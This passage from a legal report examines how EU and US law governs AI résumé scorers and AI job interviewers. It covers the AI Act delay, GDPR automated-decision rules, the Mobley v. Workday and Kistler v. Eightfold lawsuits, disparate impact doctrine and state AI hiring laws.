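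The ban matters more for AI interviewers than for résumé scorers because interviews capture the applicant's face and voice. Sellers can avoid the ban by scoring only the applicant's words, as Hirevue says it does for recorded interviews. A cheating detector that tracks where an applicant looks may also be legal, but one that treats signs of anxiety as evidence of cheating probably isn't.

### Decisions made only by software

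The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already limits fully automated hiring. Article 22 gives people the right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them, and the law's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. Employers can make such decisions if the applicant explicitly consents or if the decision is necessary for a contract, but they must then let her request human review, give her point of view and contest the result. Having a recruiter approve every rejection may not avoid these rules. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could cover a résumé or interview score that recruiters almost always follow.

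### The argument over the delay

The European Parliament and Council justify the delay on the grounds that the technical standards for compliance were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise providers. They concluded that keeping the original date would have added costs that outweighed the benefits, and they say the changes do not lower the level of protection. Cooley adds that companies would have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks.

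Opponents see the delay as a loss of rights. In November 2025, more than 100 civil society groups called the Commission's wider package of digital reforms the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities accepted some of the practical reasons for the delay, but they were concerned about postponing central protections while AI was developing so quickly. They asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency.

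The case for waiting is strongest for duties such as accuracy, because there is no agreed way to measure the accuracy of an adaptive interview. It is weak for notices and explanations, because an employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that software scored them or why it rejected them. The Commission added to the uncertainty by missing the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on high-risk systems. It did not publish even a draft until May.

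## Lawsuits and state laws in the United States

The United States has no national equivalent of the EU AI Act, so rejected applicants have to rely on state laws and on federal laws that Congress passed before AI hiring tools existed. Two lawsuits in California are testing how far those laws reach. *Mobley v. Workday* is about whether a software company can be liable for discrimination when its customers do the hiring, and *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* is about whether applicants can see and correct their scores. Both mainly concern résumé scoring, and no court has decided whether either company broke the law.

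### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells HR software that includes tools for screening applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

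Workday argued that federal discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, not software vendors. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not find workers for employers. But the law's definition of an employer includes an employer's agents, and Lin held that Workday could be an agent if its customers had handed it the job of rejecting or advancing applicants.

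She contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40. The company that made the spreadsheet software is not an agent, because the software plays no part in deciding whom to hire. She also described a vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. An employer that didn't know this would not have discriminated intentionally, so nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the vendor was.

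At that stage, the judge had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. She dismissed his claim that Workday discriminated on purpose but let him argue that its tools had a discriminatory effect. His 100 rejections helped him get that far, but they would prove much less at trial. If employers interview 5% of applicants as qualified as he is, only 0.6% of such applicants would be rejected 100 times in a row by chance. If employers interview 2%, about 13% would be rejected that many times in a row.

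In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a collective. In June 2026, she also let claims under California law proceed, even for people who live and apply for jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly runs its tools from California. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday could be liable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. Workday says the claims are false and that its tools do not make hiring decisions, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

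More than 15,000 people have joined the collective action against Workday. On 10 November 2026, the company asked the judge to break it up and to reject a class action that could cover millions of applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that no evidence shows its AI scored most of the 15,000. It also says applicants describe the same rejection or silence at 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak because most job applications end in rejection or silence, so applicants can describe similar outcomes even where rejection rates differ. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

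### Who is responsible for an AI interviewer's questions

Under Lin's reasoning, the task an employer delegates matters more than whether a person or software performs it. Interviewing is a traditional part of hiring, so a vendor whose AI interviewer scores applicants and rejects those with low scores seems at least as much like the employer's agent as Workday does.

A vendor whose product only asks questions and transcribes the answers has a better defence. It could compare the product to an email program, which Lin said is not an agent just because an employer uses it to send rejections. The comparison works for a one-way interview with the employer's own questions, but less well when the software adapts its follow-up questions, because it then affects what evidence the recruiter sees. No court appears to have ruled on this.

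*The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) points out that the age collective excludes people whom employers screened only on criteria the employers had chosen. An AI interview can mix the employer's choices with the vendor's. If the voice agent ends the call when an applicant can't work weekends because the parcel company told it to, the company set that rule. If the agent stops asking Joanne Pruitt about her shift experience after one vague answer but gives other applicants three chances, the difference comes from the vendor's model. To separate the two, a court would need a log showing which questions the employer wrote and which the model generated. The employer could still be liable for both, since it cannot escape discrimination law by delegating its hiring.

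### Kistler v. Eightfold

In January 2026, Kistler and Bhaumik sued Eightfold, which gives job applicants a match score from 0 to 5. In *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, they allege that the company bases its scores partly on data applicants never submitted, such as social media profiles and online activity. They also say employers often reject low-scoring applicants before anyone reads their applications.

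The plaintiffs suing Eightfold argue that its scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the 1970 law that governs credit and background checks. Their case does not depend on bias. The Act covers reports on people's character or personal characteristics, among other things, when a company assembles or evaluates the information and supplies it to employers for hiring decisions.

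If the court agrees, employers would have to tell applicants about the report in a separate document, get their permission, and give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. Eightfold would have to show applicants their files on request and investigate any errors they reported. Damages are $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so one violation for each of 10,000 applicants could cost $1 million to $10 million, even if no applicant proved that they lost a job because of a score.

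Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses data that candidates intentionally share or its customers provide. In April, it asked the court to dismiss the case. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) summarises the company's argument that the Act doesn't apply to software that employers use internally to analyse what applicants tell them. The case has moved to federal court, which does not appear to have ruled on the request.

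Eightfold's argument might work better for an AI interviewer, because applicants supply the answers themselves. The Act also excludes reports that contain only a company's own "transactions or experiences" with a person, which could cover an interview transcript. A grade fits that exclusion less easily if it also draws on outside profiles or other people's interviews. In 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that collecting people's data to train a scoring algorithm could bring a company under the Act, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025. A vendor that supplies one interview to several employers would look more like a credit bureau.

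If the Act did apply, Pruitt could point out a transcription error before the company rejected her. She would find it harder to dispute a low grade for communication, because the Act's correction procedure covers inaccurate or incomplete information, not opinions.

### Disparate impact in three steps

Mobley's remaining federal claims are for disparate impact, which means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate job-related justification. The applicant doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate. Suppose 400 Black and 400 white applicants take the parcel company's AI interview, and 80 of the Black applicants and 120 of the white applicants pass. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race and sex, a case would have three steps:

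1. **Disparity.** The applicants identify the practice and show that it caused a significant difference. Here the pass rates are 20% and 30%, an impact ratio of 0.67, and chance would rarely produce so large a gap.
2. **Job-relatedness.** The company has to show that the interview is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. A test of lifting 100 pounds, for example, might be justified for a warehouse job but not for an office job.
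3. **Less discriminatory alternative.** The applicants can still win if another method would serve the company equally well with a smaller gap, and the company refuses to adopt it. For example, better speech recognition might raise the number of Black applicants who pass to 110 without making the scores less accurate.

Age claims, such as the one the 15,000 people joined, are easier to defend against because the defendant has to show only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. At micro1, ranking applicants by AI score favoured younger people, but an employer could defend the ranking if the scores reflected skill. Two federal appeals courts have also held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate impact claims over age, though Lin disagreed.

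### How a structured interview affects the defence

A structured interview mainly helps an employer at the second step. The employer can show that it based the questions on the job's duties and judged everyone by the same criteria, which is easier to defend than a recruiter's hunch. But consistent questions do not prove that the answers predict job performance. Hirevue's scores for recorded interviews correlated modestly with performance, and micro1 measured only whether people passed another interview. Adaptive follow-ups also weaken the defence if some applicants get more chances than others to meet the same criterion.

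A structured interview can also help applicants, because scores on a common scale make a disparity easy to calculate and an expert can test alternative scoring methods on saved recordings.

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result does not excuse an employer's use of a discriminatory test earlier in the process. In Avery and colleagues' trial, the AI scorer more than offset the loss of women who had dropped out. Women deterred by the recorded format might still have a claim, although *Teal* concerned people who failed a test, not people who chose not to finish one.

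### The federal retreat

In April 2025, President Trump issued an order to eliminate the use of disparate impact liability as far as possible. Lexology Pro's *Uncertain future of disparate impact* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had closed its pending disparate impact charges by the end of September. The EEOC has also said that it will not start or continue such lawsuits, according to Mondaq's *Disparate Impact, Divergent Paths*.

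In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the government on the law, told the EEOC that the agency's disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional. Those guidelines are the source of the four-fifths rule and explain how employers can show that a test is job-related. The opinion also requires applicants to prove that a practice is unreasonable.

The opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so applicants can still sue. They must first file a charge with the EEOC and can go to court after it closes the charge. But they lose the help of an agency that can demand an employer's records, which is a serious loss when the evidence is inside software they can't examine.

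States can also act under their own laws. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general issued joint guidance in September confirming that they can still enforce disparate impact law. New Jersey's rules have expressly covered automated decision tools since December 2025, according to Clark Hill. Texas's AI law, by contrast, prohibits only intentional discrimination.

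### State laws that affect AI interviews

| Law | Main duty | Applies from | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act | Explain the AI and get consent before it analyses a recorded video interview | 1 January 2020 | The Act names no enforcer and sets no penalty |
| Illinois Human Rights Act amendments | Avoid AI that has a discriminatory effect, and give notice of AI use | 1 January 2026 | State human rights agencies, and individuals |
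| California Civil Rights Council regulations | Follow discrimination law when using automated systems, and keep their data for four years | 1 October 2025 | Civil Rights Department, and individuals |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Give notices and disclosures | 1 January 2027 | Probably the attorney general, as under the law it replaced |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Tell applicants the tool's name, its purpose and the data it uses | 1 October 2027 | Probably the attorney general for notices; the state human rights commission for discrimination |

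The Illinois video law clearly covers one-way video interviews analysed by AI. It does not cover résumé scoring or phone calls, and it is unclear whether it covers live video conversations with an AI. Employers that rely solely on the AI's analysis to decide who gets an in-person interview must also report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. An employer can avoid this duty by having a recruiter take part in the decision.

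The 2026 Illinois amendments apply to both résumé scorers and AI interviewers. The state's draft rules would require employers to name the tool and its vendor in job postings and keep records for four years, according to Nelson Mullins' *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). But Illinois postponed the rules in June, so employers must give notice without final instructions. From January 2027, Illinois will also apply disparate impact liability to hiring methods that don't use AI, Barnes & Thornburg's *The State of Employment Law* reports.

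California's regulations define automated decision systems to include those that analyze word choice, voice or facial expressions in online interviews. The regulations also treat a company that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent, even if software does the screening. This definition of an agent is close to Mobley's theory and gives applicants in California a stronger basis for suing a vendor.

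Colorado repealed its original AI law before it took effect. The replacement has narrower notice and disclosure duties, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*. Connecticut doesn't require employers to audit for bias or explain a rejection, though courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing. The Washington Legal Foundation notes that Connecticut employers don't have to disclose a tool when applicants would obviously know they were interacting with one. That exception could cover an AI interviewer, but not a résumé scorer that applicants never see.

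### What a transcript can prove

Many people in the Mobley collective may struggle to show that Workday's AI ever scored them, whereas an applicant interviewed by an AI knows that she was. Unlike a résumé score, an interview can produce a transcript that shows what the AI asked, how it recorded her answers and whether it followed up, and a recording that reveals where it misheard or interrupted her. If the AI repeatedly cut off an applicant who stutters, the recording would be strong evidence for a disability claim. A transcript can also help the employer, for example by showing that the applicant gave a poor answer to a fair question.

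Applicants cannot prove disparate impact with one transcript. They would have to compare groups, which requires many people's results and each person's race, sex or age. In the Mobley case, Workday says the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it.

No general federal law entitles applicants to a copy of their interview. California's privacy law lets them request the personal information that larger businesses hold about them. In most other states, they may have to sue and then seek the transcript through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial.

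Applicants may also have to seek evidence from the employer instead of the vendor. In May and July 2026, the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Strydom explains that the data is in password-protected customer accounts, which Workday's contracts prevent it from freely accessing. If AI interview vendors have similar contracts, a group of applicants might have to request recordings from hundreds of employers. The court also let Workday withhold its bias tests of one tool because its lawyers had used them to give legal advice. An employer therefore can't count on a vendor's tests for its own defence.

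Interview recordings may be deleted before anyone asks for them. Federal rules generally require private employers to keep hiring records for one year, but in July 2026 the EEOC proposed eliminating its record-keeping requirements. The Illinois video law requires employers to delete an applicant's interview within 30 days if she asks, which protects her privacy but may destroy her best evidence.
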